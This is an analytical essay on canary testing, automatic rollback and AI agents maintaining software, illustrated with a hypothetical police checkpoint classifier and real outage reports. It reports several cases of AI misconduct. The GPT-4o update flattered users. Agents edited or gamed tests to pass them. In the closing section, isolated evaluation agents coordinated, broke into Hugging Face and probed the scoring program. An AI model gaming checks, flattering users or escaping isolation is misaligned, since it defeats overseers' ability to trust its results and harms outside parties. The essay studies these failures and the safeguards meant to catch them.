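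Shadow testing measures the same difference with far less labour, because both versions see the same photographs. If the candidate is wrong on 3% of photographs that the incumbent gets right, and right on 1% that the incumbent gets wrong, verifying about 23 disagreements gives the same chance of detection as the 6,000 labels, and that many would occur in less than half a day of traffic. It therefore makes sense for the force to compare classifications in shadow and keep the canary for effects that appear only when the system acts, such as queues, crashes and drivers' reactions.

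### Why checking repeatedly causes false alarms

Engineers don't want to wait 30 weeks to look at the results. They want to know about a severe fault within minutes, so they check repeatedly. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix did this with Kayenta, although Kayenta's statistical tests are valid only if used once.

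Each check is another chance for random variation to look like a fault. Suppose two versions are equally good and engineers test for any difference at the 5% significance level after each tenth of the data. Over those ten checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With a hundred checks it is about 37%, and with no limit on the number of checks a false alarm becomes practically certain. The engineers would reject good candidates or learn to ignore the alarm.

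A sequential test keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5% however often anyone looks. The simplest version for the checkpoints assumes that the incumbent's error rate is known to be 10% and keeps a running measure of the evidence that the candidate's is 12%. The measure starts at 1. Each wrong decision multiplies it by 0.12/0.10 = 1.2, and each correct one by 0.88/0.90, or about 0.978. If the candidate's error rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

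0.10 × (0.12/0.10) + 0.90 × (0.88/0.90) = 0.12 + 0.88 = 1,

so the measure has no tendency to grow. A result called Ville's inequality states that such a measure, if it can never be negative, has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The engineers can look after every vehicle and stop the canary when it does.

If the true error rate is 12%, the test needs roughly 1,500 canary decisions on average to stop the candidate. If it is 20%, the test needs roughly 170. It stops worse candidates sooner, which a fixed test at the end of the period cannot do. But its threshold is stricter, so an ordinary test is better for someone who really would look at the results only once.

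Lindon and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on a single average. At Netflix, an important metric is the delay between pressing play and the start of the film. A new version can leave the average delay unchanged and still make a few viewers wait much longer. Lindon and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of delays. Around the measured share of delays below each possible length, they draw a band that contains the true share. For n delays and a 5% chance of error, a band meant for one look extends

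ε = √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n))

on either side, or about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 delays. The sequential version uses bands that hold at every moment of the test. An alarm goes off when the canary's band separates from the control's in the bad direction.

If the versions are equally good, such a test would usually run forever, so Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule that ends the canary when any remaining difference would be too small to matter. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) describes another method, which shortens the test by first adjusting for known differences between the devices in each group. The checkpoint engineers could adjust for differences between night and day in the same way.

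### Finding the bad update among hundreds

A canary is easiest to interpret when only one thing changes, and Google advises running one canary at a time. Azure cannot always do this. In 2020, it had more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received several on the same day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that Microsoft built to decide which update, if any, has caused a fault.

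Gandalf forecasts the normal number of each kind of fault from the past 30 days and reacts when the actual number differs by more than four standard deviations. Each fault then counts as a vote against updates that the same machine received shortly before it, and in favour of updates that came only afterwards. Gandalf also checks whether the fault is concentrated on machines that received the suspected update. Finally, a classifier trained on past cases decides whether the damage is widespread enough to stop the release. A fast analysis covers the hour before and after each update, while a slower one looks back over 30 days because some faults take time to appear. In one case, Gandalf detected the problem more than 32 hours after the update.

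Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that runs customers' virtual machines. Li and colleagues report that 92.4% of its alarms were correct (its precision) and that its recall was 100%. Here, 100% recall means that no bad update caused a high-impact outage, not that Gandalf caught every fault, so smaller faults may have escaped.

For the services that manage the cloud, Gandalf's reported precision is 94.9% and its reported recall is 99.8%. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 faults, which is a recall of about 95% by the usual definition. The 99.8% would fit if the two misses had been divided by all 1,200 or so deployments, most of which had nothing wrong with them. Both recall figures are good, but the difference between missing 5% of faults and missing 0.2% matters if each miss could be a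 wrongful shooting.

Gandalf also replaced a good deal of human work. Engineers had previously approved releases by email, and the new system cut the time for a full release by more than half. It sometimes caught problems that engineers had dismissed. In one case, it stopped an update because of failures in another component. The team responsible for the update called the failures irrelevant, and the release manager overrode the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team then found that its own change had caused the failures. But people were still involved. Component teams supplied the verdicts used to train the classifier and adjusted the weight of misleading error messages, and Gandalf's monitoring pages received hundreds of visits a day.

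### Three releases that passed their tests

Both systems mainly check for crashes, delays and automatically reported errors. AI models can get worse without causing any of these, as three releases from 2025 and 2026 show.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update had passed OpenAI's offline tests, which did not measure sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off but did not identify sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April 2025. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update the next day.

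The trial measured approval, which flattery tends to increase. A larger trial or a better statistical test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Training had the same bias because the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. OpenAI also believes that several changes that looked beneficial individually may have caused the problem in combination. It has since promised to block releases based on expert judgement even when the numbers look good.

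Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lay outside the model. On 5 August 2025, some requests to its model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of those who used the programming tool Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected more than others, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Two other faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

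Anthropic normally releases changes to small canary groups first, but it does not say what the canary releases of these changes showed. Its evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had been complaining since early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation and did not open an investigation until late in the month.

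The first fault also affected too small a share of decisions for a canary to detect easily. Suppose a similar fault affected 0.8% of checkpoint decisions and raised the error rate on those decisions by 20 percentage points. The overall error rate would rise from 10% to 10.16%, and detecting that would take over 400,000 decisions in each group. Checking each type of server separately would take far fewer decisions, but the engineers would first have to suspect the servers.

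A similar episode followed in Claude Code in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one change was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made the program keep deleting it at every later step, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. A 30-minute canary could not have caught the bug either, since no new session would have been idle for an hour.

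Anthropic also told the model to write shorter answers. Several weeks of internal testing found no harm, but after users complained, a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. Anthropic then promised broader tests, longer trial periods, gradual releases and more use of the public version by its own staff.

### When nobody reports the error

In all three episodes, the faults came to light after people had used the product, and Anthropic credits its users with helping to find the faults in Claude. Users could see that an answer was bad, had records of it, and lost nothing by complaining. InfoQ (2026) reports that one outsider, Stella Laurenzo, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files.

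A driver stopped by armed police, by contrast, may not know that software chose the vehicle, may have no access to the record and may fear the consequences of complaining. Suppose 10% of the incumbent's stops and 12% of the candidate's are wrongful, and one wrongly stopped driver in 50 complains. Detecting the resulting rise in complaints, from 0.20% to 0.24% of stops, takes about 170,000 stops in each group, compared with 3,000 if every wrongly stopped driver complained. If the candidate's wrongful stops more often end in detention, and only one in 100 of the drivers it wrongly stops complains, its complaint rate falls to 0.12%, and it would look better than the incumbent in the canary despite treating people worse.

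Missing reports can also count as good results. Spinnaker offers a setting that replaces missing values with zeros, for metrics where no data means no errors. If neither group has any data, the metric passes. This is sensible for a web server that records every failure. But if engineers applied the setting to complaints from people in custody, a lack of complaints would count as proof that nobody had been wronged. Kayenta can instead treat missing data as a failure, but only if someone has decided that the data should exist. Poor signals were a problem at Microsoft too. Of the two faults that Gandalf missed, one had incomplete logs and the other produced only a generic error message.

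A weapon system may produce the evidence used to judge its own success. Suppose a drone's software records a strike as successful when its classifier reports an armoured vehicle before the explosion and wreckage afterwards. A candidate that mistakes school buses for armoured vehicles would record each destroyed bus as a success. It would also find more targets than the incumbent, so it would look like an improvement by this metric.

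An independent person could check a random sample of stops and strikes, including those that nobody had complained about. Checking a stop means finding the driver and establishing what the police knew at the time, which takes much longer than the minute needed to label a photograph. After a strike, the vehicle may have burned, the witnesses may be dead and the site may be under enemy control. If the strikes couldn't be checked, the canary would have no true error rate to compare, however many strikes it included.

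## When does automatic rollback restore a working system?

A canary or a weekly sample can show that a new version is failing, but the force then needs a way to return to one that works. At the checkpoints, automatic rollback depends on five things. A measurement has to trigger it. The force must have kept an earlier version that it knows to be good. It must also have kept everything that version depended on, such as its settings, its list of vehicle types, the format of the photographs and, for a system built on a language model, its written instructions, or prompts. The force needs a working connection to the roadside computers. Finally, the old version must be able to read whatever the new one has written, such as entries on a watch list.

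### How bad a reading should trigger a rollback?

The curators' weekly check of 200 random photographs could trigger a rollback. The table shows what happens if software rolls back the system whenever the number of correct answers, normally about 180, falls to a set limit. The last two columns assume that accuracy has dropped to 85%, which adds 500 errors a week among 10,000 vehicles.

| Roll back at or below | False alarms while accuracy is 90% | Average wait after a drop to 85% | Extra errors during the wait |
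| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 176 correct | about 10 a year | 1.1 weeks | 550 |
| 172 correct | about 2 a year | 1.5 weeks | 730 |
| 168 correct | one in 3.6 years | 2.7 weeks | 1,330 |
| 164 correct | one in 50 years | 7.2 weeks | 3,600 |

A high limit catches a real fault sooner, but it also removes versions that are working normally. Suppose each false alarm restores a version that is one point worse, and somebody reverses the mistake after a week, so that each false alarm causes 100 extra errors. A limit of 172 then leads to fewer errors than a limit of 168 if real five-point drops happen more than once every three years. Requiring two consecutive readings of 172 or lower would cut false alarms to about one every ten years, but the average wait to catch a real drop would rise to 3.6 weeks.

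Crashes and failed requests give a signal within minutes, but the same trade-off applies. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) gives the example of a monitor that raises an incident when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. A lower threshold or a shorter period would make it more sensitive but could produce more false alarms, and an automatic rollback would act on false alarms that an engineer could dismiss. The study found that 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised in Microsoft's generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in the company's other cloud services.

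The monitors also missed many incidents. People reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of those in the other services. A rollback that relied on the monitors would have come late or not at all in those cases.

### Old software with a faulty new file

Restoring a model is not enough if something it depends on has changed. Suppose an update to the checkpoint system reorders the list of vehicle types, so that type 7, which used to mean "armoured vehicle", now means "bus". If the force restores the old model but keeps the new list, the system will report every armoured vehicle as a bus. The model would still pass a test on the reference set if the test used the old list.

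Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had a failure of this kind on 18 November 2025. It uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model relies on a file listing the traits, or features, it should consider, and software regenerates this file every few minutes to keep up with new attacks. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The traffic software could accept at most 200 features and normally used about 60. The faulty file exceeded the limit, and the software failed on machines across the network.

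Software had generated the file and sent it everywhere without human involvement. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first customer errors in Cloudflare's timeline. But engineers were still updating the database in stages, so each new file could be good or bad. The network recovered and failed again, and the team at first suspected an attack.

At 13:05, engineers moved two affected services to an earlier version of the traffic software. This only reduced the damage, because the earlier version had the same problem with the file. By 13:37 they were working on restoring the old file. They stopped the automatic generation of new files, put a known good file into the distribution queue by hand and forced a restart. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

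If the generator had kept running, it could have replaced the good file with another bad one within five minutes. Sadeghian and colleagues pause retraining after a rollback for the same reason.

### Machines that could not download the repair

CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs partly in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a new file of detection rules, and computers that loaded it began to crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Computers that came online after that were safe. Some of the affected computers could download the good file after a restart, but others crashed again before they could download it.

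People had to repair those machines individually, sometimes with a bootable USB drive or a recovery key for an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July. More than 97% of sensors were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. Full recovery took ten days, although the company had withdrawn the bad file in little more than an hour.

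The new rules had passed an automatic check. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one of them used a 21st piece of input, while the sensor supplied only 20. The checking program was also written for 21. None of the 12 fixed cases in the automated development tests made the sensor read the 21st input. Four earlier rule files had not done so either, so their success in service was no evidence that the next one was safe. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages. After the incident, it began releasing rule files in stages too, with a rollback if an early stage shows problems.

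The checkpoint computers would have the same weakness if the program that fetches updates stopped whenever the classifier crashed. Some devices avoid this by keeping the old version of their software and running it if the new version fails to start. This would not replace a classifier that starts normally but gives wrong answers.

### Automation that blocked its own repair

Stored data can prevent recovery even when there is a good version to return to and the connection works. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to software incidents, calls rollback a "blunt tool" that does not restore all of a system's stored state. Suppose a new checkpoint version adds the type "armoured cash van" and writes it to the watch list. The old version doesn't have that type, so after a rollback it might skip those entries or stop when it reaches them. Engineers can prevent this by releasing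 a version that can read the new type before releasing one that writes it.

In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, had an outage of more than 14 hours that began with its own maintenance software. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, this software manages the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program regularly writes a new plan for the addresses, and three others apply the plans.

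On the night of 19 October, one of the three programs fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it finished, it was overwriting a newer plan with an old one, in effect an accidental rollback. Another program's routine clean-up then deleted the old plan because it was many generations out of date. That plan was now in use, so all the addresses for the region disappeared.

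The deletion also prevented all three programs from applying another plan. Engineers identified the source of the problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after just over two and a half hours. AWS then switched this automation off worldwide until it could repair the fault.

Later that morning, false alarms caused software to remove working machines from service. AWS uses load balancers to spread work among machines, and removes any machine that fails a health check. Some new machines came into service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed the check although nothing was wrong with them. Software repeatedly removed machines and put them back, which overloaded the checking system and caused it to take still more working capacity out of service. The errors stopped after engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am, nearly three hours after AWS's monitoring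 had detected the problem. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity the software can remove.

### Failures that outlast their cause

Restoring DynamoDB did not bring back all the services that depended on it. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each physical server and must renew it every few minutes. The leases had expired during the outage. When the database returned at 2:25 am, the management software tried to renew them across the whole region, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. After trying several remedies, they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines at 4:14 am, and by 5:28 am the software had renewed all the leases. Further backlogs delayed full recovery of EC2 until 1:50 pm.

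In a metastable failure, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state that sustains itself after the shock has passed. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a common example, the retry storm. The simulated server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. If a request gets no answer within four steps, the client sends it again.

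A brief surge in demand causes a short delay, and the server catches up. A longer surge leaves more than 140 requests waiting, over four steps of work, so the server starts to receive second copies of requests it has not yet answered. If every request arrives twice, the server receives 60 per step but can handle only 35. The delay grows, and clients send more copies. In the simulation, the backlog kept growing after demand had returned to 30.

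The same could happen at the checkpoints if a slow new version caused photographs to pile up and the cameras kept resending them. The old version could easily handle normal traffic, but after a rollback it would also have to process the full queue and the repeated requests. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) includes a simulation in which a queue is still full ten minutes after the load has dropped.

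Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that incident reports repeatedly describe drastic measures, such as a restart or a halt to communication, as the only way to stop a metastable failure. Such failures are easier to prevent. In their model, the failure disappears if clients wait longer before each retry, or if the server handles original requests before retries. They also describe a case at a gaming company in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling, so a monitor that checks only for overload could miss some metastable failures.

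Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one lasted over three days. About 45% of the triggers were hidden bugs or engineering errors such as faulty updates. Rollback can remove a faulty update, but it seldom ended the failure by itself. Their table of 21 incidents lists a configuration rollback in only three, each time with another measure such as a restart or a policy change. In more than 55% of cases, engineers reduced the load directly, for example by dropping requests.

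Huang and colleagues also explain that operators accept this risk because caching increases capacity. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache of recent answers handles 90% of them. If a bad update empties the cache, a rollback restores the software but not the stored answers, and the database faces ten times the load it can handle. Still, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud company, says such failures are rare and that ordinary safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures.

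### What an earlier version cannot fix

Rollback changes only what a system does afterwards. With a limit of 172 correct photographs, the checkpoint system makes about 730 extra errors before the rollback. The force can delete wrong entries from its watch list if its records show which version made them, but it cannot undo a driver's night in custody or a shooting. If the force uses the results of stops as training data, some of the errors may also pass into the next candidate.

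The Cloudflare outage had both reversible and irreversible effects. On an older version of the traffic software, the faulty file caused no crash, but every request received a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real visitors, and restoring the file could not recover those visits. Some automatic email moves also failed, but Cloudflare later reviewed and corrected all the affected messages.

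Rollback can also lower accuracy when the world has changed. In the example of repainted vehicles, the old version is right on 90% of ordinary vehicles and 40% of new-looking ones, while its replacement is right on 88.5% and 80%. If the force has installed the replacement and the share of new-looking vehicles then rises to 50%, the replacement's accuracy falls to 84.25%. If a reading below 85% triggers a rollback, the old version returns and accuracy drops to 65%.

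The curators could prevent this by running both versions on the latest verified sample before switching. A difference of 19 points would be obvious even with 200 photographs. But the rollback would then have to wait for people to supply the answers, which is acceptable for a slow decline but much less so for a sudden fault.

The third limit is that every stored version may contain the fault. Suppose creep costs the system half a point a week and nobody notices for 30 weeks. Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 75%. If the force keeps the ten versions before the current one, the oldest dates from week 20, and its accuracy is

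90 − (20 × 0.5) = 80%.

Rolling back to the oldest stored version therefore recovers only five of the 15 lost points. The last version with an accuracy above 88% dates from week 3, and the force would have needed to keep 27 earlier versions to reach it. If the force stored only every fourth version, ten versions would cover about 40 weeks, but the newest might be several weeks old. The version from week 3 would also not account for later changes in traffic, and it might no longer work with the current cameras.

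A fault introduced all at once can go unnoticed for just as long. CrowdStrike's sensor had contained the mismatch since February 2024, about 20 weeks before the crashes, so the last ten weekly copies of the sensor would all have had it. Withdrawing the July rule file worked because the mismatch did no harm until a rule used the 21st input, but programmers still had to correct the sensor.

### How often does rollback work?

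Engineers have good reasons to rely on rollback despite these limits. Most of Google's incidents follow a recent change, and engineers can reverse the change without diagnosing the problem. The technical publisher O'Reilly lists rollback among "generic" remedies, which help in many kinds of outage. *Failures and Fixes* describes a team that later wished it had rolled back a change, because this would have ended the incident and pointed to the cause.

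*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty et al., 2022) covers 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. According to Satarin's (2023) slides summarising the study, engineers ended 22.4% of the incidents by rollback, more than by any other method. Among incidents caused by faulty configurations, rollback ended 47% and direct corrections ended 21%. Repairing code or configuration by hand took significantly longer than reversing the change. In Microsoft's generative-AI services, rollback ended 15.2% of incidents.

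These percentages do not show how often engineers tried a rollback and failed, so they are not success rates. They probably also understate how useful rollback is, because Microsoft's tools resolve many problems before they become serious incidents, and a bad update that Gandalf stops in its first stage may never appear in such a study. But the figures mostly reflect decisions by engineers who had already looked at the problem, so they provide little evidence of how well an automatic trigger would have identified when to roll back.

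The generative-AI figures are more relevant to the checkpoints, since those services also depend on the quality of a model's answers. In 14.5% of the incidents, the service ran without technical errors but produced invalid output, and users were often the ones who noticed. The case for rollback without diagnosis also assumes that someone knows which change to reverse. At Cloudflare, engineers took two hours to find out that the file was the problem, and restoring the old one then took less than an hour.

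## Do the safeguards hold when AI agents do the maintenance?

In the outages at Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and AWS, human engineers found and repaired the faults. A force with five curators and no engineers would have to leave that work to AI agents. Besides retraining the classifier, the agents would have to change the software around it whenever the force bought new cameras, the vehicle register changed its format or the curators added a vehicle type.

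Researchers have measured AI maintenance mainly on ordinary software, where tests serve as the reference set. A test is a short program that runs the software and compares the result with the right answer. A hidden test is one the agent cannot see. Engineers call it a regression when a test that passed before a change fails after it.

### Twenty changes in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 change requests each, built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They used the original developers' tests as hidden tests. An agent receives one request at a time, in a fresh conversation, and starts from the code as it stood after the previous request. It gets no feedback on whether its last change passed.

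The agents completed 95% of requests on average when given one at a time, but only 51% of the chains ended with every test passing. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, completed the most chains, at 67%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 53%.

Most of this gap arises because small chances of failure add up over many requests. If each request has a 95% chance of success, independent of the others, a chain of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of no failures. The agents completed 39% of chains without a failure or regression at any step, and the rest of the 51% had failures or regressions that were later repaired. At one change a week, an agent like this would probably make a mistake at the checkpoints within five months, even if no mistake led to another.

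But mistakes do lead to more mistakes. The table shows how often agents completed the next request, grouped by how many earlier requests were still failing.

| Model | No earlier failures | One | Two | Three or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

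The decline occurs partly because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. But agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the developers' code instead of their own. They later repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that had started to fail.

In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a test that had been passing, usually one that covered its own earlier work. For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of failure was damage to behaviour unrelated to the request, although Cuadron and Gupta used a language model to sort the causes and regard that result as only indicative. At the checkpoints, an agent adding a vehicle type might damage the reading of number plates, and a gate that tested only the new type would not detect it.

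### Messy code or unnoticed mistakes?

Agents could harm later work by writing code that works but is hard to build on, or by leaving mistakes that nobody has noticed. Which problem occurs affects how many people are needed, because more tests can catch mistakes, but engineers might have to rewrite messy code.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects to five agent systems, each with two language models. The agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own. They completed these later tasks with all earlier tests still passing 33.6% of the time when they started from the developers' code and 19.6% of the time when they started from their own.

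The difference came almost entirely from unnoticed mistakes. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code already failed an earlier test when the next task began, and only 1.9% of those tasks ended with every test passing. The agents also solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often in these cases. When the inherited code passed all its tests, they did as well as on the developers' code (56.6% compared with 54.3%, within the margin of error). Cuadron and Gupta similarly found that success on the next request was only about one percentage point lower on agents' verified code than on human code.

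No combination of agent and model kept everything working through all three tasks in more than 24% of sequences. This partly reflects how hard the tasks were, since no combination solved more than 53% of the first tasks, which had no earlier work to inherit. The two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were also not among the strongest available in October 2026.

Messy code may take more than three tasks to cause problems. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 tasks, each with up to 20 rounds of changes. All 20 models wrote code that scored worse than the developers' on a maintainability index that penalises complicated logic. Most models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided them in more than half.

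Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, while for 11 of them each regression tended to break a smaller share of the tests. This is weak evidence of a trend, because if every model were equally likely to get better or worse, at least 12 of 20 would get worse about one time in four. The tests were also not fully hidden, because one agent read the failing tests and wrote instructions for a second agent that changed the code.

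Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, found clearer signs that errors compound, in larger tasks that changed 27 files on average. They used 98 tasks from seven projects and combined two measures in one score. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent gets to pass. Precision is

(tests fixed + 1)/(tests fixed + tests broken + 1).

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an agent that adds every feature but breaks as many tests as it fixes scores about 67%. Models that scored above 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38% when they did the tasks in sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93% to 21% on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library.

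As the sequences went on, the agents kept adding features at a nearly constant rate, but precision levelled off. When Claude Opus 4.6 broke a test, Deng and colleagues tracked that test through the rest of the sequence. In the later stages, a growing share of the failures were inherited from earlier tasks or involved tests that could no longer run. The newest models in this study date from early 2026, so the 38% is outdated, but later models still do worse on code with undetected failures.

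### A check from outside the agent

Most of these experiments had no gate to block changes that failed the tests, so mistakes were still in the code when the next task began. Where the agents' code had been verified, it was a sound basis for further work. This supports testing every version on a reference set, provided that the tests come from a source other than the agents.

Agents are poor at writing those tests. Cuadron and Gupta found that the agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. They also asked each of the ten models to review 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them wrong. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Overall, the models were right 53% of the time, so a second agent is a poor substitute for someone who knows the answer.

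Telling the agent that verification had failed helped much more. After each failed request, the experimenters gave it only this message and one chance to make a repair. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59% on average, and a repaired mistake no longer harmed the next request. However, because the agents did not know what was wrong, their repairs also broke other things, and the share of chains with a regression rose by 3 to 9 points.

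In a further experiment with two models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of telling the models only that their work had failed. At the checkpoints, however, naming the photographs a candidate got wrong would reveal more than a verdict does, so the curators would need a larger reference set to keep the same statistical guarantee.

Chain completion fell by at most two points when the experimenters wrongly rejected one in ten correct changes, but most of the check's benefit disappeared when they rejected half of them. A small team of curators could therefore make some mistakes without losing the value of the check.

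The tests must also measure what matters, which may include how much text the system processes as well as how many problems it solves. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 35 releases of Qwen Code, a program that gives a language model its instructions and tools. They kept the model fixed and ran every release twice on the same 50 programming problems. The share solved varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, but the text processed per problem rose from about 391,000 tokens in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest.

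Qwen Code had more than 300 tests that checked that its functions worked, but none measured how well it solved realistic problems or how many tokens it used doing so. One release passed every automatic check even though it used 52% more tokens than the previous day's version and solved no more problems. Similarly, a checkpoint test could confirm that the classifier starts, reads a photograph and returns a valid vehicle type without checking that the type is correct.

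Showing that particular releases solved fewer problems is harder. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of problems, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for the difference between two equally good releases. The clearest drop that Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced to a specific change was about seven points. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, and there were 34 pairs of successive releases to compare. Fifty problems can reveal a large rise in cost, but they are too few for a gate meant to catch small losses of quality.

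### Release gates for agents

Two systems from 2026 try to build an outside check into the maintenance cycle. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes an agent that uses a product as a customer would, reports what breaks and writes the repairs. After each round, a regression check runs the product in realistic conditions. For one of the two products it maintained, a cryptocurrency trading toolkit, the check makes sample trades on a copy of a blockchain and verifies that the account balances change as they should. Over seven weeks, the agents made more than 1,094 accepted changes to the two products, and the check found no regressions.

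Roy states that this count covers only regressions that the system's own check can detect. The work also describes a failure that weaker tests missed. An agent built a service that passed 38 tests, but nobody had ever started it and sent it a job, and every job it later received failed. An agent must now write exact instructions for trying out each new feature, and a weaker model that knows nothing about the code has to follow them. The model is weaker because a stronger one might guess what the instructions left out, and the gap would go unnoticed.

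The system also tests its checks by planting errors for them to catch. For more than 70 rounds, the checks caught only a third of one type of error, information that was true but outdated. A panel of three language models gave inconsistent results, so the lasting solution was a set of fixed rules for the patterns the checks had missed. These rules then caught every planted error, but because they target known patterns, this result is little evidence that they would catch new kinds of error.

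The Kitchen Loop still depends on someone paying attention. It has five conditions for slowing or stopping the agents, but only two act fully automatically. Those two respond to a backlog of changes or a lack of useful work. By default, failed regression checks stop the loop only after three bad rounds in a row. A lasting decline in quality only triggers a warning to the operator.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) focuses on what the improving system may change. The acceptance tests for a new ability must exist before the ability does, and every change must pass all the older tests. The improver can propose new policy rules but cannot edit the machinery that judges its proposals. Changes that tighten the rules take effect automatically, but changes that loosen them need a person's approval. For every formally checked safety property, the checker must also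 catch deliberately broken versions of the system, to prove that the check can fail.

In Soni's tests, none of 432 attacks caused an unauthorised action. A small model improved from 20% to 70% accuracy on examples kept out of its training, and the gate rejected a candidate that had become more confident without becoming more accurate. The formal proof that no action can bypass the controls covers all 291 states of a simplified model of the software, not the software itself. Roy's and Soni's results show that such gates can run, but they are weak evidence of how many faults get through, because each measured their own system and wrote their paper alone.

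The rule about strictness would be hard to apply at the checkpoints. A version that stops more vehicles is stricter about smuggling but looser about whom the police may stop. When a delivery company repaints its vans, the necessary update is neither stricter nor looser, so a person would have to approve it. Permission controls also don't ensure that decisions are correct, since the system could be authorised to make every stop and still mistake school buses for armoured vehicles.

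### When the agent works on the score

The failures so far could all be accidental, but an agent can also improve its test results without doing the task any better. Roy reports that language models often alter a test or add code whose only purpose is to pass it. While building their grading program, Cuadron and Gupta found ways to defeat it, which they then had to block.

The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

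The case shows that capable agents may investigate the scoring system as well as the task, and that a leading AI company failed to keep these agents isolated. They had been given a hacking task, so an agent in charge of camera software might behave differently.

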